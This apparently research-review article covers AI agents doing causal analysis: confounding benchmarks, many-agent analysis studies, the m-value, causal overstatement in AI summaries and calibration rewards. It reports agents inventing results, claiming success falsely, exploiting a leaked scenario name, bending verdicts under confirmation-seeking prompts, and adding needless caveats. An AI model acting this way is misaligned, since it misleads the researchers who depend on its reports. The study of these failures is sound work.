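Chen and colleagues tested 30 models or model settings, including versions of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Max, but no model as new as GPT-6 Astra. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average, 68.0%. Optimal designs achieve 78% to 85%, and designs chosen at random achieved 52%. Extra reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its default setting, 67.8% at high effort and 65.4% at the highest. The table gives the survival rates of three leading models.

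| Scenario | Claude Opus 4.5 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna, basic version | 77.2% | 78.5% | 69.9% |
| Hidden electromagnetic interference, basic version | 69.6% | 70.0% | 69.7% |
| Interference, with changed conditions | 31.2% | 32.9% | 32.6% |
| Noisy weather readings, with changed conditions | 27.3% | 32.5% | 24.3% |
| Average of all 14 scenarios | 68.0% | 67.8% | 67.8% |

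The overall averages understate how well these models handled confounding. In the two hardest scenarios, conditions change between the test flights and the final missions. In the weather scenario, for example, the share of flights with storms drops from 70% to 30%, which changes which design is best. The models cannot detect this change from test flights made before it. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 74.4% over the other 12 scenarios, just below the winning threshold.

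The written reports give stronger evidence that agents seldom understood what was happening. Three language models graded the reports, and only 5% to 7% of sessions earned credit for causal reasoning. The graders agreed only moderately on this part of the score, but the low scores fit how the agents behaved. In the interference scenarios, low-flying drones are lost more often, but the cause is electromagnetic interference, which happens to be stronger at low altitude. Only two sessions in this group reached the top level of survival, and neither report earned credit for explaining why.

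Understanding the cause also helped agents avoid mistaking luck for a good result. If an agent sends 20 drones with a true survival rate of 75%, the observed rate will be below 65% or above 85% about one time in five, so an agent that picks the best batch may pick a lucky one. Among sessions with survival rates of 75% to 85% in testing, survival in the final missions rose by 3.0 points for those with a sound causal explanation and fell by 4.5 points for the others.

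Selection bias was a large part of the difficulty. Agents averaged 63.8% in scenarios with it and 72.5% in scenarios without it. A leak in early runs suggests that recognising the problem was harder than solving it. The software revealed the name of the scenario, which in one case included the words "env shift". Agents that repeated the leaked name in their reports had survival rates 18.5 points higher, on average, than the same models achieved after Chen and colleagues fixed the leak.

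Agents were also poor judges of their own success. In 39 sessions they claimed success with designs that fell clearly short of the threshold. Before it had seen any results, GLM-4.7 announced that its mission was complete and that it expected more than 75% of its drones to survive, but 50.1% did. The final missions showed the mistake, but an agent with only observational data has no such test to correct it.

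## What changes an AI agent's conclusion when the data stay the same?

Outside a benchmark, researchers usually don't know the right answer, so they cannot score an agent's estimate. They can still give many analysts the same data and question and see how much the answers differ. The first of these many-analyst studies used human teams.

In 2018 Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026, *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*). The estimated odds ratios ranged from 0.89 to 2.93 (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026, *ForkSCOPE*). In a larger 2022 study by Nate Breznau and colleagues, 73 teams used the same international survey to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Their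 estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and the analytical choices that Breznau and colleagues could identify left 95.2% of the variation unexplained.

Studies like these need dozens of volunteer teams, but AI agents are much cheaper. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026), each agent took about 15 minutes and $1.68, and fitted 100 statistical models. Researchers can therefore repeat an analysis hundreds of times and change only the AI model or a sentence of the instructions.

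### Differences without any steering

*Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) reports that two agents given the same instructions and data can reach different conclusions. One source of variation was how the agents' code ordered records that had the same date, which affected which record counted as the first.

Other choices are more visible. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund. One of the six questions they asked was whether trading volume had grown. Agents that measured volume in dollars found growth of 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found a decline of 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variance in the answers. Both answers can be correct, because when the share price rises, the dollar value of trading can grow even if fewer shares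 are traded.

A user's choice of underlying model also partly determines which method the agent uses. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose autocorrelation (how well one price change predicts the next), while all the agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 chose the variance ratio.

### An instruction to find support

Bertran and colleagues varied the instructions. They ran 4,946 analyses with four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Qwen3) on three questions. The first was Silberzahn's question about red cards. The second was whether people who watch more television news have policy views that fit their ideology more closely. The third was whether AI tools make programmers slower, using data from a randomised trial. For each question, every agent had to estimate the same quantity and state whether its analysis supported the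 hypothesis.

In pilot runs, some agents invented their results or repeated the published red-card findings from memory. Bertran and colleagues therefore had another copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit the full record of each run. A third of the runs failed the audit, and the failure rate depended on the persona, a description in the prompt of how the agent should approach the work.

| Persona | What the prompt added | Runs that failed the audit |
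|---|---|---|
| Negative | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Standard | Nothing | 23% |
| Positive | The hypothesis is true | 22% |
| Confirmation seeking | Search for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strong confirmation seeking | Maximise the support, no matter how | 57% |

Agents with the strong confirmation-seeking persona supported the hypothesis more often than agents with the negative persona, by 34 percentage points for the television question and 66 points for the programming trial. Discarding the runs that failed the audit narrowed these gaps but did not eliminate them. The auditor could read every step the agent took, which the reader of a finished report usually can't.

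This kind of instruction can also change an agent's conclusion while barely changing its estimates. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) distinguish an analysis's estimates from its verdict, the final judgment on whether those estimates support the hypothesis. They gave Breznau's immigration question to Claude Code (running on Claude Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running on GPT-5.5). Each agent did the task 20 times under each set of instructions, typically producing between a dozen and several dozen estimates per run.

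With ordinary instructions, 2 of the 20 Claude Code runs concluded that immigration reduces support for social policy. When Alizadeh and colleagues told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best matched the hypothesis, 18 of the 20 runs reached that conclusion. But the average share of estimates that were negative and statistically significant rose only from 18.7% to 26.0%, which could be due to chance. With Codex, the number of supportive conclusions rose only from 3 to 5.

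The change came from how Claude Code drew a conclusion from its estimates. A plan might set a rule in advance, such as that the hypothesis has support if at least four of six outcomes show a significant negative effect. With ordinary instructions, ten of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, but with the new instruction only two did. In one run, Claude Code noted that 16 of its 18 main effects had the expected sign and called that support.

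Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change mainly to missing rules, since 12 of the 20 plans written under the new instruction contained none. But 18 of the 20 runs reached a supportive verdict, including at least six of the eight whose plans did contain a rule, so missing rules can't be the full explanation. A rule in the plan gives little protection if the agent doesn't have to apply it when drawing its conclusion.

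Claude Code was doing what the prompt asked, so these verdicts don't reveal any hidden preference about immigration. But someone who reads only the conclusion can't know what the prompt asked for, so Bertran and colleagues want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

### A belief without an instruction

A user may also reveal a belief without asking for a particular result. The evidence is mixed on whether this changes an agent's findings, as it is on whether researchers' own beliefs change theirs. Bertran and colleagues note that in the red-card and immigration studies, the teams' prior beliefs were only weakly related to their results. But George Borjas and Breznau later reanalysed the immigration study and found that teams with anti-immigration views tended to report that immigration had negative effects on support for welfare, while teams with pro-immigration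 views tended to report positive ones.

Miao and colleagues tested AI agents on four disputed questions: whether immigration affects support for welfare, whether coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question they wrote two opposing personas, each with a short statement of belief. They gave both personas the same request to analyse the data rigorously and did not ask for a particular result. Twenty agents per persona, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, each ran ten statistical models in each of ten rounds. Each agent then chose one of its 100 models as its main finding.

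The agents' findings followed their assigned beliefs on all four questions. In the human immigration study, the two camps' average estimates had differed by 2.8 percentage points of welfare support for each percentage point of immigration. The agents' estimates differed by 2.0 points, or 72% as much. Miao and colleagues also shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years, which removed any real association with welfare attitudes. The agents still reported opposed findings, with a smaller gap of 0.8 points, so beliefs alone were enough to produce a disagreement.

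In the first round, the two camps' estimates were nearly identical. They moved apart over the next nine rounds as the agents saw their results and decided what to try next, and further apart when the agents chose a main finding. That final choice can greatly change the reported effect even if every model is reasonable. Suppose 100 models produce estimates that follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest will typically be about +2.5 and the lowest about −2.5, so two agents could report effects 5 points apart from the same models.

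Two agents with opposite beliefs both ran simple regressions and found small negative associations between immigration and support for welfare, but they handled confounding differently in their notes. The anti-immigration agent summarised its results as "immigration → less welfare support". The pro-immigration agent wrote that its approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds" and planned to adjust for stable differences between countries.

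The pro-immigration agent's objection was sound, because countries with many immigrants differ from others in many ways. But it applied equally to the other agent's regressions. Adjusting for a few personal characteristics shrank that agent's estimate for support for public healthcare from −0.0020 to −0.0007, which suggests that confounding accounted for much of the association. In these two runs, an agent raised confounding only when the result conflicted with its assigned belief.

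Across thousands of the agents' models, adjusting for country made a positive estimate somewhat less likely. The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Models that used the share of residents born abroad mostly gave negative estimates, while those that used recent migration flows tended to give positive ones, and the pro-immigration agents used flows more often.

Alizadeh and colleagues found no such effect on the same immigration question. When the prompt began by saying that the agent believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy, the average estimate moved from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations for both Claude Code and Codex. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 out of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 out of 20 for Codex, changes small enough to be due to chance. In Bertran and colleagues' study, agents given positive and negative personas also differed only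 modestly in how often they supported the hypothesis.

Several differences in design could explain why Miao and colleagues got another answer.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stated belief | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One sentence at the start |
| Comparison | Two opposite beliefs | One belief and no stated belief |
| Procedure | Ten rounds, each drawing on earlier results | A written plan, then the analysis |
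| Result compared | The one model each agent chose | The average of all models in a run |
| Main agents | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code with Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5 |

The ten rounds look like the most important difference between the studies. In the first round, Miao's agents had read their beliefs but had not yet seen any results, and their estimates barely differed, much as Alizadeh and colleagues found. Comparing averages instead of chosen models would hide the effect of the final choice, but that can't fully explain the different findings, because the averages also diverged in Miao's later rounds. Comparing opposite beliefs should also produce a larger gap than comparing one belief with none. The choice of agent seems less important, since Miao and colleagues found similar gaps with Codex running on GPT-5.4. No experiment has yet varied these features one at a time.

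An experiment by the economist Scott Cunningham suggests that freedom of method matters too. In *Claude Code 45* (2026), he asked 300 agents to estimate the effect of minimum wages on employment. A third first read a summary of four papers that had found job losses, another third read about four that had found no effect, and the rest read neither summary.

The first 150 agents had to use the same version of difference-in-differences, which treats a minimum wage increase as a yes-or-no event. Their estimates were distributed similarly regardless of what they had read. The other 150 could choose among three estimators, including an older regression that their instructions warned about. Agents that had read about job losses chose the older regression about 24 percentage points more often than the others, and their estimates became more negative.

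The regression gave nearly the same answers as the newer method when both covered the same years, so it was apparently not the cause. But it allowed agents to study longer periods and to use the level of the minimum wage instead of a yes-or-no event. More than two thirds of the agents that had read about job losses used the level, and none of the others did. Using the level also changed what the estimates meant, so some of the shift comes from agents answering a different question. In *Claude Code 50*, a later post about the experiment, Cunningham describes logs in which an agent runs a model, looks at the result and says it will try another.

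Even in the first 150 runs, where the estimates were alike, agents that had read about job losses wrote more confidently that minimum wages reduce employment. Alizadeh's confirmation-seeking prompt also changed the interpretation but not the estimates.

### The m-value

A reader who sees one model out of 100 would like to know how typical it is. Miao and colleagues propose a measure of this, the m-value (short for multiverse value). Let $t_0$ be the reported result, and let $T$ be the result of an analysis drawn at random from all those that a reasonable analyst might have run on the same data. The m-value is

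$$m(t_0)=2\min\bigl\{P(T\le t_0),\;P(T\ge t_0)\bigr\}$$

The m-value resembles a p-value, but it is based on other possible analyses of the same data rather than the same analysis of hypothetical new samples. If a report were drawn at random from the reasonable analyses, it would have a 5% chance of an m-value below 0.05.

Nobody can list every reasonable analysis, so Miao and colleagues estimate the distribution with a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. For the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of three personas (for, against and neutral) and recorded every model the agents fitted, about 6,000 in all. An AI reviewer removed those with serious errors, leaving 4,392. The whole exercise cost about $100. Of the remaining models, 71% gave a negative estimate. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval of a single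 analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty on this question than the sampling of respondents did.

Miao and colleagues then compared 897 analyses from the human teams with this distribution. One human estimate was 12.2 standard errors below zero. About 1.5% of the agents' analyses were at least that far below zero, so the human estimate had an m-value of 0.03. Overall, 13.5% of the human analyses had m-values below 0.05. Among statistically significant analyses, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents. Miao and colleagues interpret this excess as a sign of substantial selective reporting.

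It could also have other causes. About a fifth of the human analyses used model types that the agents never tried. The agents' models also went through a step that corrected their standard errors where necessary. The human analyses did not, so some may look extreme because their standard errors were too small. An m-value also depends on which agents and personas generated the comparison, although Codex agents ranked the human analyses very similarly.

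### Biases that every analysis shares

A wide spread of results shows that the answer depends on the analyst's choices. A narrow spread doesn't show that the answer is right. Ignoring sampling error, we can write the estimate from analysis $i$ as

$$\hat\theta_i=\theta+B+d_i$$

where $\theta$ is the true effect, $B$ is a bias common to all the analyses, and $d_i$ is the error specific to one of them. The differences between estimates depend only on the $d_i$. If an unrecorded confounder makes $B$ larger, every estimate moves by the same amount, and both the spread and the m-values stay exactly as they were.

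The m-value can even count against the best analysis. Suppose coffee is harmless and a data set on coffee and lung cancer doesn't record smoking. Of 1,000 agents, 990 adjust for various combinations of age, income and diet and report relative risks between 1.5 and 1.7. The other ten find dental records that partly reveal who smokes, adjust for them and report 1.1. A relative risk in the middle of the large group has an m-value close to 1, while 1.1 has an m-value of 2 × 10/1,000 = 0.02.

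Gao and Xiao reanalysed a published study using a method in which one agent lists the choices open to a study's authors, a second discards the invalid options, and others run the remaining combinations and check the code. Of the 192 resulting analyses, 93% had the same sign as the published effect, and 91 of those were also statistically significant. The agents then ran a placebo test on earlier outcomes, a kind of negative control, and only one of the 91 passed. The placebo test revealed a problem that the analyses' agreement on direction had not.

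Wide disagreement also does not indicate confounding. The largest gap between personas in Bertran and colleagues' study, 66 points, came from the programming trial, where random assignment had ruled out confounding. Conversely, estimates can be similar despite confounding. In the nurses' study of hormone therapy, successive adjustments gave similar estimates, all far from the result of the hormone therapy trial.

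AI agents may be especially likely to share a bias, because many of them run on the same few models. All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents estimated trends with the same type of regression, and none used the approach that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study with similar questions. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this. None of Cunningham's first 150 agents adjusted for covariates. They all assumed that trends were parallel without adjustment, so all 150 estimates could be biased if that assumption fails.

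Letting agents read one another's work doesn't solve this. After receiving written reviews from other agents, 42% of Gao and Xiao's agents changed how they measured something, but the spread of results stayed about the same. When they saw the five top-rated reports, the spread fell by 80% to 99% among agents that settled on the same kind of measure. Much of this convergence was imitation. On the volume question, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

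Outside reviewers can also miss a shared bias. In Miao and colleagues' study, 86% of the agents' reports passed an AI review, and in a sample of 40, a majority of three human experts passed 78%. Both kinds of reviewer saw a summary of the chosen model but not the 99 models the agent had tried and set aside. They were also told not to fail an analysis for limitations that any reasonable analysis of the same data would share. An unrecorded common cause of immigration and welfare attitudes is such a limitation, so a report could pass however large the resulting bias was.

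## How does an association become a cause in AI-written summaries?

A careful analysis can still mislead people if its summary overstates the findings. In the nurses' study of hormone therapy, current users had a 39% lower adjusted risk of heart disease than women who had never used hormones. A writer can report this in at least four ways.

| Wording | What it claims | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
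| Hormone use **is associated with** less heart disease | Users have less heart disease than non-users | A difference too large to be chance, in a sample that resembles the people described |
| Hormone use **is linked to** less heart disease | Literally the same, though it hints at a cause | The same, plus a warning that the link may not be causal |
| Hormone use **reduces** heart disease | Women would have less heart disease with hormones than without | A randomised trial, or an observational design with a convincing case for its assumptions |
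| Women **should** take hormones to protect their hearts | The benefits outweigh the harms | Good evidence of the effect, its size, the harms and the alternatives, and a judgment about what matters to the women |

The nurses' data supported "is associated with", but the later randomised trial contradicted "reduces" and "should".

Researchers disagree about whether "is linked to" suggests causation. Wang and Yu (2025), in *Causal Interpretations in Observational Studies*, class "linked with" as correlational, while Loftus (2024), in *Position*, lists "is linked to" among the "weasel words" that hint at causation. A hedged sentence such as "Hormones may reduce heart disease" is still a causal claim, though a less confident one. But Wang and Yu count such sentences as correlational, because earlier research found that general readers often struggle to tell hedged causal claims from correlational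 ones.

### The habit in the source texts

Researchers were presenting associations as causes long before AI tools could. Loftus collects several counts from medicine. In four leading obesity and nutrition journals, 31% of observational papers from 2006 had inappropriate causal language in the title or abstract. In the top four medical journals of 2010, 56% of observational studies recommended a medical practice, and only 14% of those called for a trial to confirm the result.

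The largest count comes from a study of social science by Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. It covered 194,631 articles on cross-sectional studies, which measure everything at a single point in time. According to Silicon Canals, 46.3% of the articles used causal language about their own results in the title or abstract. The share stayed near 20% from 1980 to 2000, then climbed to over 60% by 2024, when it ranged from 46% in sociology to 84% in business research.

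The classifier that did this coding learned from a language model's labels and probably missed some causal language. Two of the researchers also read a sample of articles from prestigious venues and found that only 68% were strictly cross-sectional, so some of the causal claims may have had better support than the count suggests. Neither error is likely to explain a threefold rise.

Most of that rise came before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it. AI tools may be adding to it now. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after AI writing tools arrived, while assertive verbs stayed about as common. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the field could also explain the drop.

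Researchers in experimental fields can also claim more than their evidence supports. Interpretability researchers study the inside of AI models, often by altering a component and observing how the output changes. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. They judged that 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than the method supports, or 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit".

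One example involves a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a concept from a model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the concept. Researchers often write that the model "encodes" the concept, which suggests that the model uses it. To establish that, they would have to change the activity and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. In the study by Joshi and colleagues, language models did the coding and agreed with one another only moderately. The researchers also stress that they measured wording, not whether the findings were reliable.

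### What AI summaries do to the claim

Isch and colleagues also tested how people and GPT-4.1 summarised 28 real abstracts. Nearly 900 American graduates each read one abstract in one of four versions and described the study's findings in their own words. The table gives the share of summaries that made a causal claim.

| Version of the abstract | Human readers | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
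| Rewritten as an association | 49.6% | 89.8% |
| Original, with a note that the study could not establish causation | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, with the note and AI feedback on the problem | 59.4% | 30.3% |

Rewriting the abstract helped people most, while an explicit warning helped the model most. GPT-4.1 still made a causal claim in nine out of ten summaries of abstracts that contained none.

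In a follow-up, Isch and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. When they asked for plain language or for the real-world significance of a study, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the abstracts did. When they asked for caution, the rate of such claims averaged 5.0%, although GPT-4.1 did not improve. The Annenberg School for Communication's *When Causality is Overstated, AI Can Help or Make It Worse* confirms that some prompts produced fewer overstatements than the abstracts. Giving the models full articles instead of abstracts made no detectable difference.

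Asking for accuracy had the opposite effect in an earlier study, *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: statements about a whole category of people, results in the present tense, and recommendations. One abstract reported that each additional healthy factor "was associated with" a lower risk of diabetes in women with a history of gestational diabetes. ChatGPT-4o wrote that every healthy choice "significantly lowers" the risk.

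Overall, the odds of a broad conclusion were twice as high in the AI summaries as in the abstracts. For full medical articles, the odds were almost five times as high in the AI summaries as in summaries that experts wrote for doctors. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the AI summaries did.

| Model | Simple request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
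|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +4 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +67 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +60 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +73 |

Across the models, asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, just as telling people not to think of something can make them think of it, but they did not test this. Another possibility is that "do not introduce any inaccuracies" doesn't specify which error to avoid, whereas a request for caution comes closer to doing so.

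If an abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer, a summary that used "is associated" counted as broader, although the change of tense adds no causal claim. These figures therefore do not show how often summaries turned an association into a cause.

### Newer models

Peters and Chin-Yee found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. Later tests used different measures, and their results varied by model and task. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite single scientific findings as news and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the new version sounded more or less certain. Gemini 3.5 Flash made about 50% of the findings more certain and 20% less certain. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 32% and 24%. GPT-5.4 more often made findings less certain (31%) than more certain (15%).

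In tests with five smaller models, adding instructions to preserve the original's meaning and certainty made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common, but around 40% of the rewrites still changed it. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20% had become more certain after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A finding that passes through several agents before it reaches a reader could become more certain in the same way.

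GPT-6 Astra can be too cautious. Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, gave 12 models 77 paragraphs from computer science papers. When they asked only for polishing, no model added unsupported doubts. When they asked for a paragraph that would survive peer review, GPT-6 Astra retracted 7.9% of the claims and softened another 38%, compared with 0.4% and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5. Two doctoral students checked a related set of rewrites against the full papers. They found that most of GPT-6 Astra's retractions corrected real overstatements, but most of the qualifications the models added gave a careful reader no new information.

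Yet GPT-6 Astra also overstates findings in other tasks. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested it on 40 open research questions. The model correctly judged 98% of them to be unstudied but said so plainly in only 8% of its ordinary answers, so related papers appeared to establish more than they did. Models recognised most of these overstatements when Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately.

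### From a finding to advice

Users often want to know what to do, which can lead an AI system to go straight from "is associated with" to "should". In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two Claude models (Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6) six correlations that did not justify a causal conclusion. In one, firms that had adopted AI had 15% lower labour costs, but they also differed from other firms in size and industry.

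When Okumura asked for an academic examination of the causal relationships, a specific problem, such as confounding, appeared in 92% to 100% of the models' answers. When he asked for management advice based on the same figures, the rate was 7% to 18%. In the five scenarios where the user asked for a concrete proposal or a justification, such a problem appeared in only one answer in 200. Asking the models to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships" raised the rate to 73% to 100%.

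The high rate for the academic request is unsurprising because that request also mentioned causal relationships. The low rate for advice matters more, because a manager who doesn't already suspect confounding will not ask the follow-up question. The same data led to different conclusions depending on the request, as with Claude Code's changing verdicts on immigration.

### Formulaic papers from public data

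AI tools can also increase the number of weak causal claims by making papers easier to produce. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) is a free American data set that combines interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests. In a 2025 paper in *PLOS Biology*, Suchak, Spick and colleagues found 341 papers that used NHANES to relate a single factor to a single health condition. About four of these papers appeared each year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 appeared in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

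This format easily produces false findings. If researchers test 200 factors against 50 diseases and none of them are related, about 500 of the 10,000 tests will be significant at the 5% level. Suchak and colleagues examined 28 of the papers' findings on depression, and only 13 remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. That correction accounts for chance but doesn't address confounding, so even the 13 may not be causal.

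The evidence that AI caused the surge is circumstantial. The papers follow a template that a language model could easily fill in, and the steepest growth came after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. But the number of papers had already risen to 33 that year, and paper mills (businesses that sell authorship) and software that automatically downloads NHANES data could also have contributed. Spick and colleagues later showed that chatbots could rewrite published NHANES papers well enough to pass plagiarism checks. This establishes that the method works, but not how many people use it.

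Publishers including PLOS and Frontiers have tightened their screening of papers based on public health data, and Frontiers asks for independent validation. Validating a finding in a second survey helps guard against chance results but protects much less against confounding, because a confounder that neither survey recorded can produce the same association in both.

### The dispute over banning causal words

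Some medical journals, such as *JAMA*, have reserved causal language for randomised trials. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán, who led the reanalysis of the nurses' data, objected to this kind of rule in "The C-Word" (2018). He argued that researchers who ask whether a daily glass of wine affects heart disease want to know about a cause, and that calling it an association only hides their aim. Adjusting for confounders also makes sense only if the question is causal, since confounding is a reason an association might differ from an effect. Loftus adds that researchers who avoid the word "cause" leave the causal conclusion to readers, who know less about the study's limits.

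In Isch's experiment, replacing causal words with associational ones reduced the share of readers who wrote causal summaries from 71% to 50%, so wording matters. But half the readers still inferred a cause from a text that described only an association, and the rewording had no detectable effect on what readers expected to happen if someone changed the supposed cause.

Hernán would allow causal language when researchers state their aim, explain their methods and discuss how to interpret the estimate, but not when they report the results. An AI agent could follow the same rule. For the nurses' study, it might write:

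In a study of whether hormones prevent heart disease, current users had a 39% lower risk than women who had never used hormones, after adjustment for the recorded risk factors. The difference would be the effect of hormones only if the two groups were otherwise alike. The study could also have missed early harm, because most of the users' follow-up came after their first year on hormones.

An agent that merely replaced "prevent" with "is associated with" would avoid the forbidden word, but its readers would not learn about either problem.

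## How should research agents be trained to state causal findings?

A research agent should state causal findings accurately even when the user doesn't ask about confounding. Developers can train agents to do this, but much of current training rewards overstatement.

### How training rewards overstatement

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers train it further by rewarding some answers more than others. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that reward models inherit this bias. Someone comparing "coffee raises the risk of lung cancer by 28%" with "coffee drinkers get more lung cancer, but they also smoke more" usually can't check either statement, so they may choose the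 more confident one.

Grading against known answers avoids this problem, but it can still reward overstatement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai et al., 2025) points out that if wrong answers and "I don't know" both score 0, guessing always gives the best expected score. A causal claim with a 5% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.05, while "cannot be determined" scores 0. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examines use this kind of grading. The tenth is graded by a language model, whose rubric may rate "I don't know" below a passable answer containing invented facts, so AI reviewers can favour firm findings too.

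### What a wrong claim should cost

Suppose an agent earns 1 point for a correct causal claim, loses $c$ points for a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. If its claim has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for making it is

$$p-(1-p)\,c$$

The expected score is positive only if $p$ exceeds $c/(1+c)$. With $c=3$, the agent should make a claim only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If trials confirm 60% of similar findings, making the claim would score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 on average, so the agent should abstain.

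Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in the question to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold $t$, such as 75%. The question would also include the penalty for a mistake, $t/(1-t)$ points. (For 75% the penalty is 3, although the paper mistakenly lists 2.) Stating the threshold lets one model serve both a researcher choosing which hypothesis to test next, who might accept 50%, and a hospital about to change its prescriptions, which might want 90%, with a penalty of 9.

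An agent that abstains treats a finding with a 60% chance of being true the same as one with a 5% chance. Asking for a probability preserves the difference. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the finding holds up and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If trials confirm 60% of an agent's findings, the average scores for stating 95% and 60% are

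$$0.6\times(0.05)^2+0.4\times(0.95)^2\approx 0.36$$

$$0.6\times(0.40)^2+0.4\times(0.60)^2=0.24$$

No other single number does better than 60%, so the agent gains nothing by sounding surer than its record justifies.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. An agent that states its true probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p-p(1-p)=p^2$, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. Some other scoring rules can favor deliberately wrong answers. With a logarithmic penalty, an honest answer at 60% confidence has an expected reward of 0.60 − 0.67 = −0.07, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence gets 0.

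They tested their combined reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 questions that each required facts from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. When rewarded only for correctness, the model got 63.0% of a similar test right, with an average gap of 0.37 between its confidence and its accuracy, the same gap it would have had if it had always claimed to be certain. With the combined reward, accuracy was 62.1% and the gap fell to 0.03.

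On six other sets of questions, the gap was 0.40 before training, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 with the combined reward. Calibration therefore carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The questions were about facts, mathematics and science rather than causal effects, and all had known answers.

### Where the right answers can come from

To use any of these rewards, developers need to know whether a causal claim was right.

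Simulations with hidden confounders can generate any number of cases with known answers, but their designers decide how often an association is causal. Suppose half of the exposures in the simulated worlds have a real effect, and an agent finds evidence that triples the odds of one. The odds rise from 1:1 to 3:1, a probability of 75%. In a real field where only one exposure in ten has an effect, the same evidence raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3, a probability of 25%. An agent perfectly calibrated in the simulations would still state 75% there and be right a quarter of the time. Designers can vary the share of real effects and tell the agent what it is, but in most real fields nobody knows that share. The simulated confounders may also differ from real ones, for example if they are always independent of the recorded covariates.

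Trials can settle questions about the real world, but few of them have a matching observational study. A developer could use the 106 pairs in the review of trial emulations to estimate a confirmation rate of 60% to within about 9 percentage points. That is too imprecise to check an agent's calibration separately for cancer drugs and diabetes drugs. A trial may also measure a different effect from the observational study, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean the agent was wrong. Companies that run many experiments, such as Facebook, have far more results, but these cover a narrower range of questions.

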